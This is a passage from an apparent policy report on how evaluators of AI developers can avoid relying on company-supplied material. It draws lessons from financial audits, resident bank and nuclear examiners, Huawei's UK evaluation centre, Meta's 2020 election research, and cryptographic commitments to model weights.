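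These auditors had detailed standards and professional training, and their work could be inspected. Voluntary AI evaluators have no comparable standards yet, and nobody routinely inspects their working papers, so there is no similar figure for how often they accept a developer's data without testing it.

### Adapting audit rules to AI

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, adapts several safeguards from financial auditing to AI. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships with developers. People moving between developers and auditors would face a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

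Most of these rules concern money and careers. An auditor could be paid by a public fund and have staff who own no shares in any developer and have never worked for one. If the developer supplied the wrong checkpoint, that auditor would still test the wrong model and report the result in good faith. Likewise, a publicly funded auditor at Wirecard would have believed the same letters if it had not asked the bank.

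Money may still affect whether an auditor insists on a difficult check. EY earned nearly €10 million from Wirecard over a decade, so it had a reason not to upset its client. Ernst & Whinney had less at stake, at least at first. It estimated its fee for the full ZZZZ Best audit at no more than $29,000, yet Gray accepted terms that prevented the most useful check. The Gujarat pollution trial changed other things besides pay, so it cannot show whether better pay alone would have been enough.

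Standard terms of engagement could reduce both kinds of dependence. Brundage and colleagues propose them mainly to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, but the terms could also guarantee auditors the right to ask follow-up questions and draw their own samples. A developer would find it harder to demand a letter like Gray's if every auditor had to refuse it.

Other parts of the paper deal with infrastructure more directly. Auditors would get access to training processes, governance records, staff and information about how the developer allocates its computing power. The information about computing power could help them check whether a set of transcripts is complete. They would also choose their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the developer's.

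The paper suggests that when information is too sensitive to share, an AI could summarise or analyse it for the auditor. This might protect secrets, but the auditor would depend on the developer even more if the developer ran the AI. The auditor would have to test the summaries, perhaps by reading a few of the originals on site.

Readers can see from the paper's assurance levels how much an auditor relied on the company, but the levels do not reduce that reliance. Developers and auditors could adopt the rules on disclosure and cooling-off periods now. For the two highest assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues recommend further research and early pilots.

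They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could read evaluators' working papers to check whether they had tested the developer's transcripts or just accepted them. This would often not require access to the model, so the body could start work before the technical problems are solved.

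## Resident examiners in banks and nuclear plants

Financial auditors only visit their clients, but some American regulators station their own employees at a company for years. These resident examiners get to know the company's systems and people much better than a visitor could. The risk is capture, in which an examiner's judgment drifts towards the company's interests or outlook. Even without a bribe, an examiner who meets the same managers every week may come to find their explanations reasonable, or may want to avoid a quarrel.

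Resident examiners have legal powers that voluntary AI evaluators lack, so their experience suggests which problems would remain if AI evaluators had such powers too.

### How resident teams work

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supervises nuclear plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed how well the two banking regulators guard against capture. *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) covers the Federal Reserve, and *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) covers the OCC. The bank columns of the table describe the situation at the time of those reviews.

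| | OCC | Federal Reserve | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The OCC | A regional Reserve Bank, which is a federally chartered corporation | The NRC |
| Workplace | At the bank or in OCC offices | Increasingly away from the bank | An office at the plant |
| Access | All of the bank's affairs | Internal management reports, regular meetings with managers, formal examinations | Much the same as a plant employee's |
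| Who approves findings | OCC managers and specialists review the team's conclusions | A committee from across the Federal Reserve approves the final rating | The NRC's regional office issues inspection reports |
| Longest posting | 5 years for the head of a team, 10 for the leaders under them | 5 years for team managers | 7 years |

In March 2018, the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, an average of 36 per bank. Each team splits into smaller groups that follow risks in particular areas, such as lending or the treatment of consumers. The law requires a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months, which the teams carry out as a series of smaller examinations through the year.

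OCC examiners have a legal right to question a national bank's officers under oath. They also request documents by letter, but they can't ask by name for a document they don't know exists. When they find a significant weakness, the OCC can send the bank's board a written "Matter Requiring Attention". The OCC takes formal enforcement action for the most severe problems and makes that action public.

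The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has normally stationed at least two inspectors at each operating plant. Its regulations require the owner to give them an office and let them in immediately, subject to identity, security and radiation checks. Plant employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. These rules would make it hard to stage a visit like the one at ZZZZ Best.

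Even so, resident inspectors can miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was still holding back the coolant. NRC staff had the access they needed and already knew that rust and boric acid had been clogging filters and air coolers around the reactor, but they did not recognise what this meant.

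### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Beim's 2009 report drew largely on interviews with the bank's staff. The report was confidential, which probably made it easier for them to speak frankly.

Beim later told Congress that the New York Fed had suffered from weak capture, according to GAO, meaning capture that makes supervision less effective without defeating its purpose altogether. The New York Fed had not strictly enforced its requirements because it deferred to the firms it supervised. Beim also found that supervisors relied on the banks' goodwill for information and that staff were reluctant to contradict their superiors.

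Examiners need goodwill even when they have legal powers. A legal demand produces only the documents it names, while a friendly manager may mention a problem that the examiner would never have thought to ask about. An examiner who wants managers to keep volunteering problems has a reason to be polite about the ones they have already disclosed.

People interviewed after a disaster may remember warnings as clearer than they were, or blame a general culture for their own mistakes. But these employees were criticising their own institution, and had little obvious reason to do so unfairly. The interviews are good evidence that staff saw deference as a problem, but not of how many decisions it changed.

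### The Segarra recordings

Beim's report encouraged the New York Fed to make its examiners more outspoken. In 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with rules, and placed her at Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. ProPublica reported that she sued, claiming she had lost her job for refusing to back down from a negative finding about Goldman. A judge dismissed the case without ruling on the merits, because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under.

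Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations between November 2011 and May 2012. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* published some of the recordings in 2014, in partnership with the radio programme This American Life. Senator Sherrod Brown said they confirmed that regulators were too cosy with the industry.

In a statement quoted by PBS, the New York Fed said it had dismissed her "entirely on performance grounds" and not for raising concerns about any institution. Its president, William Dudley, told senators that supervision was stronger than ever.

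Segarra's recordings capture how supervisors talked when they did not expect an audience, which interviews cannot do. In one, a supervisor advises Segarra on how an examiner should speak and behave to succeed at the Fed. In another, the senior Fed official stationed at Goldman describes one of its deals as "legal but shady", according to This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*. The recordings come from one examiner at one bank, and the public heard only a selection. They cannot show why Segarra lost her job.

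The official may have made that remark because he was too deferential to challenge a deal he disliked, or because he thought a regulator should not block something legal. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what powers he had and how he treated similar deals at other banks.

The Federal Reserve Board in Washington then reviewed whether examiners' views were reaching senior officials, and published the results in 2015. According to GAO's summary, senior officials generally received the information they needed. Records in Boston and San Francisco were sufficient to show how far teams had considered dissenting views, but those in New York and Richmond were too thin.

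In 2016, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the culture of teams in New York varied with their managers. Some managers encouraged open discussion, while others required little documentation and forbade staff to deal with a bank unless the manager was present. These findings make it more plausible that an examiner's concerns could stall within the regulator, though they do not vindicate Segarra's account of her dismissal. Her dispute was with her own superiors, and an examiner's independence from the company does not ensure that her managers are independent too.

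### What GAO could and could not measure

GAO assessed whether the agencies' policies would prevent or expose capture, not how often capture occurred. It based its criteria partly on the economic theory of collusion between supervisors and those they supervise. For its OCC review, it interviewed 69 staff and read the files of three examinations.

GAO couldn't tell from the files how the OCC's layers of review had changed the findings, because the OCC required teams to delete drafts of key documents. If an examiner had proposed a Matter Requiring Attention about a bank's lending and a superior had removed it after a call from the bank, the final letter would not mention lending. GAO could not have told whether the superior had removed it for that reason or because it was mistaken.

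An examiner could also turn a formal finding into an informal recommendation, which the bank is free to ignore. OCC policy forbids using recommendations as a milder first step before a formal finding, but GAO noted that the OCC did not track recommendations and so could not be sure that teams followed the policy. GAO added that bankers may have a personal interest in the outcome, since some bonuses depend on avoiding OCC action. The OCC replied that its own reviews had found no misuse, and it continued to reject tracking recommendations.

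The OCC monitored the risk of capture by tracking the tone of its press coverage and whether managers rotated on time. Neither measure would have revealed a finding that was dropped between drafts.

The data on careers are more informative, although incomplete. The Federal Reserve's programme for the largest firms employed 682 examiners at four Reserve Banks between 2011 and July 2016, 184 of whom had come from the financial industry, which GAO defines to include law, accounting and consulting firms that mainly serve it. In the same period 198 examiners left. At least 80 of them went to the industry, including 37 who joined one of the large firms in the programme. The Reserve Banks could not say where another 71 had gone, so the share of departing examiners who went to the industry could be anywhere from 40% to 76%.

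Eighty-six OCC employees reported from 2015 to 2017 that they were leaving for a bank or a company that owned one. Of these, 59 had learned of the job through personal connections or because the bank approached them. When an examiner joins a bank they recently examined, another examiner is supposed to check the old files for signs of favouritism. The OCC did 16 such checks in those years, and in one the reviewer noted a possible violation.

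The one-in-16 figure may be too low, because the files contain only what the examiner chose to write down. An examiner hoping for a job could have avoided asking a difficult question. The OCC also did no check on three people who left for banks they had worked on within the previous year. GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that a third banking regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had not fully put its own process for such checks into practice.

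### Statistics on distance and careers

A move to a bank does not show that an examiner was lenient beforehand. Economists have tried to measure strictness more directly.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) uses a rule under which federal and state regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Because the timetable is fixed in advance, a bank cannot choose the more lenient regulator for a bad year. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did.

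Agarwal and colleagues found that the weight state regulators gave to the local economy, and to some extent their smaller resources, had more to do with the difference than capture by the banks did. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks. The study compares agencies, so it does not show whether an individual examiner becomes more lenient after years at the same bank.

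In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) followed the careers of a large number of regulators. They found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict than when it was weak, whereas one might expect the opposite if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Banks may have had more need of people who understood the rules when enforcement was strict. If so, examiners would have less reason to be lenient, but some reason to favour complicated rules. This overall pattern could still hide individual examiners who traded leniency for a job.

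Moving examiners farther from banks can also weaken supervision. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) examined banks whose regulator had closed its local field office. After the closures, these banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks elsewhere. Local examiners had apparently been restraining the banks, perhaps because they knew more about them, though the disruption of moving the work to another office might explain some of the change. The closed offices were the regulator's own, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of placing examiners inside a bank.

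None of these studies isolates the effect of an examiner's long residence at a large bank. A regulator could measure it by randomly assigning examiners to move after either three or seven years, then having outsiders compare their findings. But the OCC supervises only 20 large banks, so such a trial would be unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Rotation and distance from the bank

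Regularly reassigning examiners limits how long a friendship can influence supervision, and a successor may notice what the last examiner had stopped questioning. The Federal Reserve Banks rotate the managers of their large-bank teams every five years for this reason. Good evidence shows whether regulators follow their rotation rules, but not whether the rules make examiners stricter.

The OCC's rotation policy also had large gaps. An examiner could lead the team examining credit risk at a bank for ten years, then the team examining asset management at the same bank for another ten. The policy covered only managers, who made up 23% of the large-bank staff. The rest belonged to a union whose agreement with the OCC did not include rotation. The OCC said it wanted to extend the policy to them but had no timetable.

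When examiners rotate out, their teams lose knowledge. If the head of a team needs a year to understand a large bank, a five-year limit means spending a fifth of each posting on learning. Staggering the moves so that the head and the other leaders do not leave together would reduce the loss, but it would also let the remaining leaders pass their assumptions on to the newcomer.

Moving the whole team out of the bank is a more drastic measure. In 2013, an international group of reviewers advised the OCC to bring its teams into shared offices where feasible. They warned that examiners "may get stale" and become too familiar with a bank's middle managers. They also expected teams to exchange information more easily in shared offices.

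The OCC began moving its resident examiners off-site but reversed course in 2017, when its head said the move was not practical. The agency's risk committee did not formally analyse how the decision would affect regulatory capture. At about the same time, the Federal Reserve was moving more of its staff away from the banks, partly to keep them from adopting the banks' outlook. The two agencies were trying opposite policies on some of the same banking groups, but GAO cites no comparison of the results.

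An examiner in another building misses chance conversations and has to arrange more meetings in advance. This matters less for reviewing loan files, which can be done anywhere, than for monitoring a trading floor, where confusion is easier to notice in person.

### Decisions elsewhere and recorded dissent

The Federal Reserve also gives the final decision on a bank's rating to people outside the team assigned to that bank. The team recommends a rating, and a committee of officials from Washington and the Reserve Banks approves or changes it. A bank that won over the team would still have to convince committee members who rarely meet its managers.

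Other teams compare the same practice, such as planning for a shortage of cash, across several banks. An examiner who has just read eight other banks' plans can see that a bank's plan is unusually weak, even though an examiner who has spent four years there may think it is normal.

The committee depends on what the team tells it, which is a weakness. The team sends its presentation about two weeks before the meeting, and a committee member is unlikely to ask about a problem that the presentation leaves out. The committee therefore required teams to include a slide on disagreements. Two New York examiners told GAO that the slide helped, and several managers there said documentation had improved. This evidence is weak because a handful of staff were describing their own procedures, and it does not show that any rating became more accurate.

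The OCC has adopted a similar safeguard since GAO's review. Its examiners must now record why a proposed Matter Requiring Attention did not reach the final letter, as GAO confirmed after seeing the new template in 2022. A reviewer can then look up every dropped finding and ask who removed it. The OCC had at first objected that recording internal deliberations would take time from examinations without improving them. That concern is reasonable, but briefly explaining each dropped finding probably takes far less time than keeping minutes of every meeting.

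An examiner who disagrees with a superior at the OCC can also appeal to an ombudsman outside the chain of command. These appeals are not anonymous, because investigators need the facts. The OCC prohibits retaliation, but an examiner may still doubt that an appeal would be good for his or her career.

### Limits on later jobs

Federal law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until one year after they leave the regulator. The restriction applies to anyone who held the senior role for at least two of their last twelve months at the regulator. Violators can be fined up to $250,000 and barred from the whole industry for up to five years.

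The Federal Reserve originally applied the ban only to the most senior examiner at each bank, with a slightly wider rule in New York. In 2016, it extended the ban to deputies and team leaders. People who led comparisons across several banks remained exempt, although they could face the same temptation. When GAO reviewed the rules, two of the four Reserve Banks did not systematically record where departing staff went, which made violations harder to detect.

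A ban on joining one employer leaves examiners many other ways to profit from leniency. An examiner could join a consulting firm that serves the bank, or wait a year for the ban to expire. A much longer or wider ban would close some of these routes, but it would also discourage people with industry experience from joining the regulator. Examiners without that experience may have to rely more on the bank's explanations. The Federal Reserve addresses some conflicts among new examiners by keeping them away from their former employer's affairs for a year.

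The OCC has been slower to use its conflict-of-interest records when it assigns staff. GAO recommended that it check for conflicts before putting someone on an examination. The OCC disagreed, arguing that this would shift responsibility away from employees. It later started a project to add conflict information to its staffing system, but by October 2024 the project was behind schedule.

### Residents and embedded AI evaluators

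Unlike an embedded AI evaluator, a bank examiner does not need the bank's consent to return after delivering a damning report. The regulator also chooses its own examiners.

The OCC and the NRC are public bodies, but fees from the companies they regulate cover most of their budgets, so their funding differs less from that of evaluators hired by AI developers than it may seem. The important difference is that the fees are compulsory, so a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a finding. A bank has some leverage because it can leave the OCC's supervision by switching from a national charter to a state one, but a developer can switch evaluators much more easily.

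Resident bank examiners also have far more time and people than Apollo Research will have in its four months at OpenAI. Apollo's staff will hardly have time to grow too comfortable with OpenAI, but they may leave before they understand its systems well. Regular return visits would help, provided that the developer could not cancel them, but a five-year rotation limit would not.

Even examiners who stay only briefly can be captured. GAO notes that a shared professional background can make regulators trust an industry too readily, and this can happen before an examiner's first day on site. AI safety research is a small field, and an evaluator may have former colleagues at the developer or hope to work there. A bar on joining the developer soon after the evaluation would address the hope of a job but not the ties to former colleagues.

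A regulator could go further and station its own staff at an AI laboratory, though Article 92 of the EU's AI Act does not create a permanent post. A resident examiner would hear about a new training run early and could follow it to the end, but would depend every day on the developer's engineers to explain it, much as New York's examiners depended on bankers. The resident might need those explanations even more than the bank examiners did, because AI models change so quickly.

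Some of the banking regulators' safeguards would work without new legal powers. An evaluator could keep every draft and record why each finding was dropped or softened, as the OCC's examiners now do for formal findings. Someone at the evaluator's own office who had never met the developer's staff could read those reasons before the report was issued. The developer would have to let that person see the evidence too, since confidential drafts may not be allowed to leave its premises.

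## Reviews hosted by the company under review at Huawei and Meta

Bank examiners work for a regulator, even when they sit in the bank, but two other groups of outsiders depended more heavily on the company they were reviewing. In Britain, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei owned and paid for a centre that searched its products for security flaws under a government agency's supervision. In the United States, Meta let academics use its systems and work with its staff to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. The academics took part voluntarily and had no legal powers.

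Both groups had strong safeguards for their independence. But both had trouble determining whether what they examined was what people were using, a problem that also arises with AI models.

### A centre that Huawei owned and the government supervised

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. British telephone companies had installed Huawei's equipment in their networks, and the government wanted to manage the risk to national security. The centre's staff of about 40 examined the products these companies used or had ordered.

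From 2014, an Oversight Board supervised the centre and reported every year to the government's National Security Adviser. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and the telephone companies. Under its terms of reference, reproduced in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, the board works by consensus, but GCHQ makes the final decision in a dispute.

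The table lists the main safeguards. The same report and the board's *Annual Report 2018*, *Annual Report 2019* and *Annual Report 2020* describe the problems. Each annual report mostly covers the year before.

| | Safeguard | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | All needed the security clearance that intelligence officers have, and worked under escort until they got it; GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers | Three recruits failed the clearance in 2017 and one in 2018, and had to leave |
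| Budget | Huawei and the centre agreed a yearly budget, which the centre's director could spend under a letter of authority from Huawei | The letter expired in December 2020 and Huawei renewed it late |
| Choice of products | The NCSC approved the yearly programme | In 2020, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice in practice |
| Deliveries | Huawei had 30 days to supply source code and 12 weeks to supply hardware | In 2020, six of nine hardware deliveries were late |
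| Reports | The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the telephone companies and Huawei at the same time | In 2019, Huawei received three reports on minor issues early |

The accounting firm Ernst & Young also audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. The government paid for the audit, and the auditors had security clearance. They checked the centre's finances, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, and whether the rest of Huawei cooperated. They did not assess whether the overall arrangement was sensible, or the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed separately. They found only minor problems, such as those in the table.

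The centre criticised Huawei harshly even though Huawei owned it. In 2018, the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. One product, the software for a 4G base station, contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A later release cut this to six copies, but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

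Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe versions of certain functions that copy data. In places, programmers had kept the safe function's name but redefined it to run the unsafe one. The 2019 report concluded that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

The board, which included Huawei executives, agreed the report unanimously. That makes the criticism more credible, although outsiders cannot tell whether the need for consensus softened the wording.

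### Matching the source code to the equipment

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. The centre's reviewers studied source code, so they had to show that this code had produced the binaries in British networks. The board called this "binary equivalence". In principle, the check has four steps:

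1. Huawei delivers the complete source code for a product, along with the compilers, scripts and settings it used to build the binary.
2. The centre builds its own binary from these materials.
3. The centre compares its binary with the one Huawei released to customers. The two need not be identical, since each might contain the date it was made, for example, but the centre must be able to explain any differences.
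4. The centre compares the released binary with the one installed in British networks.

The centre first attempted the first step in 2011, but for years it could not complete the check because a team at Huawei's headquarters was sending only part of the source code. The team extracted the code for the features that British telephone companies had bought and left out the rest. As a result, the centre was not reviewing everything that went into the equipment, though this may have seemed a sensible way to prepare a delivery.

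In December 2016, Huawei promised to supply the full code, and by the end of 2017 it had redelivered all the source code. According to the 2018 report, each new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

The formal safeguards had revealed little of this. The board's *1st Annual Report*, on 2014–15, quoted Ernst & Young's finding that the centre's controls effectively supported its independence. The board told the National Security Adviser that the risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated", and reached the same conclusion in its 2016 and 2017 reports, although the 2017 report described the missing code. The auditors were supposed to check whether the centre received code on time, but that check would not establish whether the code was complete.

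Once the centre had the full code, the second step was difficult because Huawei itself could not reliably build the same binary twice. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its outdated tools could produce different results from the same code. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.

By July 2018, the centre and Huawei had managed a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment. No British telephone company could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The 2019 report questioned whether it was worth continuing product by product, and recommended that Huawei redesign the whole process.

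By the 2020 report, the centre had verified eight builds. This was progress, but the centre had evaluated 42 products in 2019 alone, and Huawei still treated each match as a special project. The four main mobile operators used five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them. A match for one version gave little information about the others, so the centre had to analyse each separately.

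### Why the assurance was only limited

From 2018, the board told the government that it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks from Huawei's equipment. The centre could find hundreds of flaws and still be unable to say how safe the equipment was. One example is enough to show that a product has a flaw, but to vouch for the product, a reviewer has to know that the review left out nothing important. If the centre had read 80% of a product's code and found 300 flaws, it could be sure of those 300 but would know nothing about the other 20% of the code.

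The centre also analysed the binary on a 4G base station circuit board that handled traffic from outside. It found more than 600 calls to unsafe copying functions, about 11% of all calls to copying functions. Because these calls were in the binary, Huawei could not have argued that the centre had read the wrong source code.

The missing match was only one reason for the limited assurance. In its 2018 report, the board also warned that important third-party software would lose its normal support in 2020, but Huawei's products would stay in use after that. A year later, the board gave more weight to Huawei's poor engineering and its lack of a credible plan to improve. Huawei had promised $2 billion over five years for better processes, but the board described this as an initial budget for unspecified activities. The board's assurance remained limited even after the centre had verified eight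 builds.

Huawei (2019) quoted Guo Ping, the company's chairman at the time, as saying the 2019 report showed that its equipment had no backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a system. The report made a narrower claim, that the NCSC did not believe the defects found so far resulted from interference by the Chinese state. The centre had not found a backdoor, but without a reliable link between the source code and the binaries, it could not have ruled one out in code it had never seen.

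Huawei said in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that finding these problems showed the arrangement was working, as the board had said before. This was a reasonable argument, because a centre that Huawei controlled in practice was unlikely to have produced such a report. However, some of the problems had lasted for years. The centre had described many of them in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

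The NCSC got better evidence from Huawei's own systems when it chose what to examine. In June 2018, its staff attended a technical meeting at Huawei's site in Shanghai, where Huawei presented its procedure for managing software components and some evidence that its engineers followed it. The NCSC then picked a component itself, OpenSSL, and had Huawei's engineers query the live development database. The results showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws.

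The centre's work and US sanctions both affected Huawei's future in Britain. In 2020, the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, which was already replacing American components in its products. The NCSC then advised telephone companies to stop buying certain products because it was concerned that it and the centre would no longer be able to provide enough assurance about them.

### The same check for an AI model

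An AI regulator would face a similar problem in confirming that the model it tested is the one customers use, although some steps would be easier. The weights are already the file that runs, so the regulator would not need to compile anything. It could calculate a fingerprint of the weights it tested, which is a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the servers that customers use. If the two matched, the files would almost certainly be identical.

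Getting the second fingerprint would be the hard part. British telephone companies had Huawei's equipment in their own buildings, so the centre could in principle obtain the installed binary from someone other than Huawei. Only the developer holds the weights of a closed AI model, so the regulator would depend on the developer's engineers to identify the file in use, unless statistical tests or cryptographic proof could establish which file it was.

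The regulator also could not repeat the training to check where the weights came from. The centre could rebuild a binary in its own offices once it had the right materials, but retraining a frontier model would be enormously expensive, and small differences in hardware and timing could produce different weights. A matching fingerprint would therefore show that customers use the model the regulator tested, but not that the developer trained it as it described.

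The incomplete deliveries may be the most useful warning for AI. A developer's team that prepares models for outside examiners might leave out a memory feature or a tool because the examiner's request did not mention it, and the examiner could then underestimate what the product can do. This could happen without anyone at the developer intending it, and an audit of the examiner's finances and hiring would not reveal it.

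Like Huawei's base stations, an AI product can exist in several versions at once. A developer may serve the same weights with different standing instructions, filters or tools to different customers. A fingerprint of the weights would be the same for every version, so the regulator would have to decide which combinations to test and record each one.

### Academics at Meta in 2020

In August 2020, Facebook (now Meta) announced a large research project on how its platforms affected that year's presidential election. About 17 outside academics worked with the company's researchers. In the main experiments, they changed what consenting users saw on Facebook or Instagram for three months, then compared those users with others whose feeds stayed the same.

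Meta gave the academics considerable freedom:

- **Questions:** The academics proposed and chose the research questions and the design of the studies. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.
- **Data:** Meta's researchers handled the raw data about individual users, so the academics had to rely on them to extract it correctly.
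- **Publication:** Meta could not restrict or censor the findings. The academic lead authors had the final say over the text.
- **Money:** The academics were not on Meta's payroll, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

Facebook (2020) also promised that the researchers would register their plans and hypotheses in advance and release them with the results. This would let readers see whether anyone had dropped an unwelcome result. The company planned to share data with identifying details removed, so that others could run their own analyses.

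These terms were better in some ways than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood, who needed OpenAI's consent to publish non-public details. But the academics depended on Meta for nearly everything they studied, including the users, the feeds and the measurements.

Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a communications professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. He published his assessment in the journal *Science* when the first results appeared in July 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes his view that the team had done "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical" work that readers could trust. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*, he also found flaws in the process but thought Meta had mostly kept its promises.

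Even so, Wagner thought the project should not be a model for future research with companies. He wrote that the research was independent, but that "it was independence by permission from Meta". The academics had no right to demand the same terms for the next election. AI evaluators who rely on developers to grant access voluntarily are in much the same position.

In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger agreed with Wagner's assessment and joked that readers could tell the academics were independent because Meta's press release used the word "independent" 18 times.

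Meta had no veto over the papers, but it could influence how the public understood them. The campaign group Free Press (2023) accused Meta of using a few limited studies to claim there was little evidence that its platforms caused harmful polarisation. Three-month experiments cannot show how years of using Facebook affect people. An AI developer can likewise leave an examiner's report unedited but exaggerate a narrow result in its own announcement.

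### The news feed that changed during the experiment

In one experiment, some Facebook users saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses the posts. The chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources. Many readers could reasonably have concluded that Facebook's algorithm normally reduces misinformation.

However, the usual feed changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. At the start of November, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the news feed, known as "break glass" measures, to limit false stories about the election. These measures reduced users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to University of Massachusetts Amherst researchers whose work Courthouse News reported.

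Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the original paper did not account for these changes, which affected the control group. Readers may therefore have attributed the effect of a temporary algorithm to the normal one.

An invented example shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose 10% of posts in the normal feed contain misinformation, compared with 9% in the chronological feed. If emergency measures then cut the normal feed's share by 24%, to 7.6%, the chronological feed would look worse. Both measurements would be correct, but only the first would describe Facebook in an ordinary month.

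Random assignment does not solve this problem. It makes the two groups of users similar, so a difference between them probably comes from their feeds, but it does not ensure that the control group's feed is typical. Registering the research plans in advance does not help either, because they bind the researchers but not the engineers who run the news feed.

The critique does not prove that Facebook's normal algorithm spreads more misinformation than a chronological feed. The experiment still measured what happened to its participants during an unusual election, which was legitimate to study, and it ran for more than five weeks before the emergency changes. The critique applies most directly to the misinformation finding and less clearly to the findings about political attitudes.

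Repeating the experiment would not fully settle the matter, because Facebook has changed since 2020. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, a later critique, Munger argues that platforms change too quickly for researchers to replicate such studies, so regulators should require platforms to measure and disclose their own effects.

### What the outsiders did not know to ask

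The problems in both cases could have arisen without anyone being dishonest. The Banbury staff had government clearance and the academics took no salary from Meta, and these safeguards probably helped both groups publish findings the companies might not have liked. But the safeguards could not reveal to a reviewer in Banbury that a team in China was leaving out code, or to a reader in 2023 that Meta's engineers had changed the control group's feed.

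Wagner's presence did not prevent the problem either. An observer can watch how researchers make decisions and whether the company interferes, but may not hear about a change made by engineers outside the project. A committee of the US House of Representatives publicly documented the emergency measures in 2023, but someone still had to compare the dates of the engineers' changes with those of the experiment to see that the measures mattered for it.

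The centre had a technical test that the incomplete code could not pass, so it knew something was wrong before it had the full explanation. The Facebook experiment had no equivalent test. A daily chart of misinformation in the control group's feed might have shown a sudden drop in early November, but researchers who did not know about the emergency measures could have attributed the drop to the news around the 3 November election.

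An examiner of AI models could use both approaches. It could ask the developer for a dated list of every change to the model, filters and standing instructions during the examination, including changes by teams not involved in the examination. It could also send the same questions every day and investigate if the answers shifted. The list might omit a change that nobody thought important, and the daily questions might show a shift without explaining it.

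## Trials of technical checks on what the developer supplies

Even a full list of changes to a model is only as reliable as the engineers who write it, so computer scientists have built tools that use mathematics or special hardware to check some of what a developer supplies. Developers, academics, non-profits and the government institutes of Britain and Singapore have taken part in trials of these tools. No regulator appears to have used its legal powers in a trial yet.

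### Commitments to the weights

Before an examination, a developer can hand over a fingerprint of the weights, called a cryptographic commitment. An examiner who later sees the weights can tell whether they have changed.

Many systems calculate the commitment with a Merkle tree. If the weights fill 200 gigabytes, for example, the developer might split the file into about a million blocks and calculate a fingerprint, or hash, of each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this about 20 times until a single hash remains, which is the commitment. To check one block later, the examiner needs only that block and about 20 other hashes, so the rest of the file can stay secret.

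Committing to a very large model is feasible. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve, a research prototype from Anthropic and several collaborators, took about 39 minutes to commit to a model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.

A commitment stops the developer from changing the model unnoticed between two checks of the weights. But the developer could have committed to the wrong checkpoint, or its servers could be running something else. Ticong also points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a customer who gets the commitment only from the company being checked has no independent way to identify the model. A regulator with access to the weights could calculate its own commitment.

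### Tests inside a secure enclave

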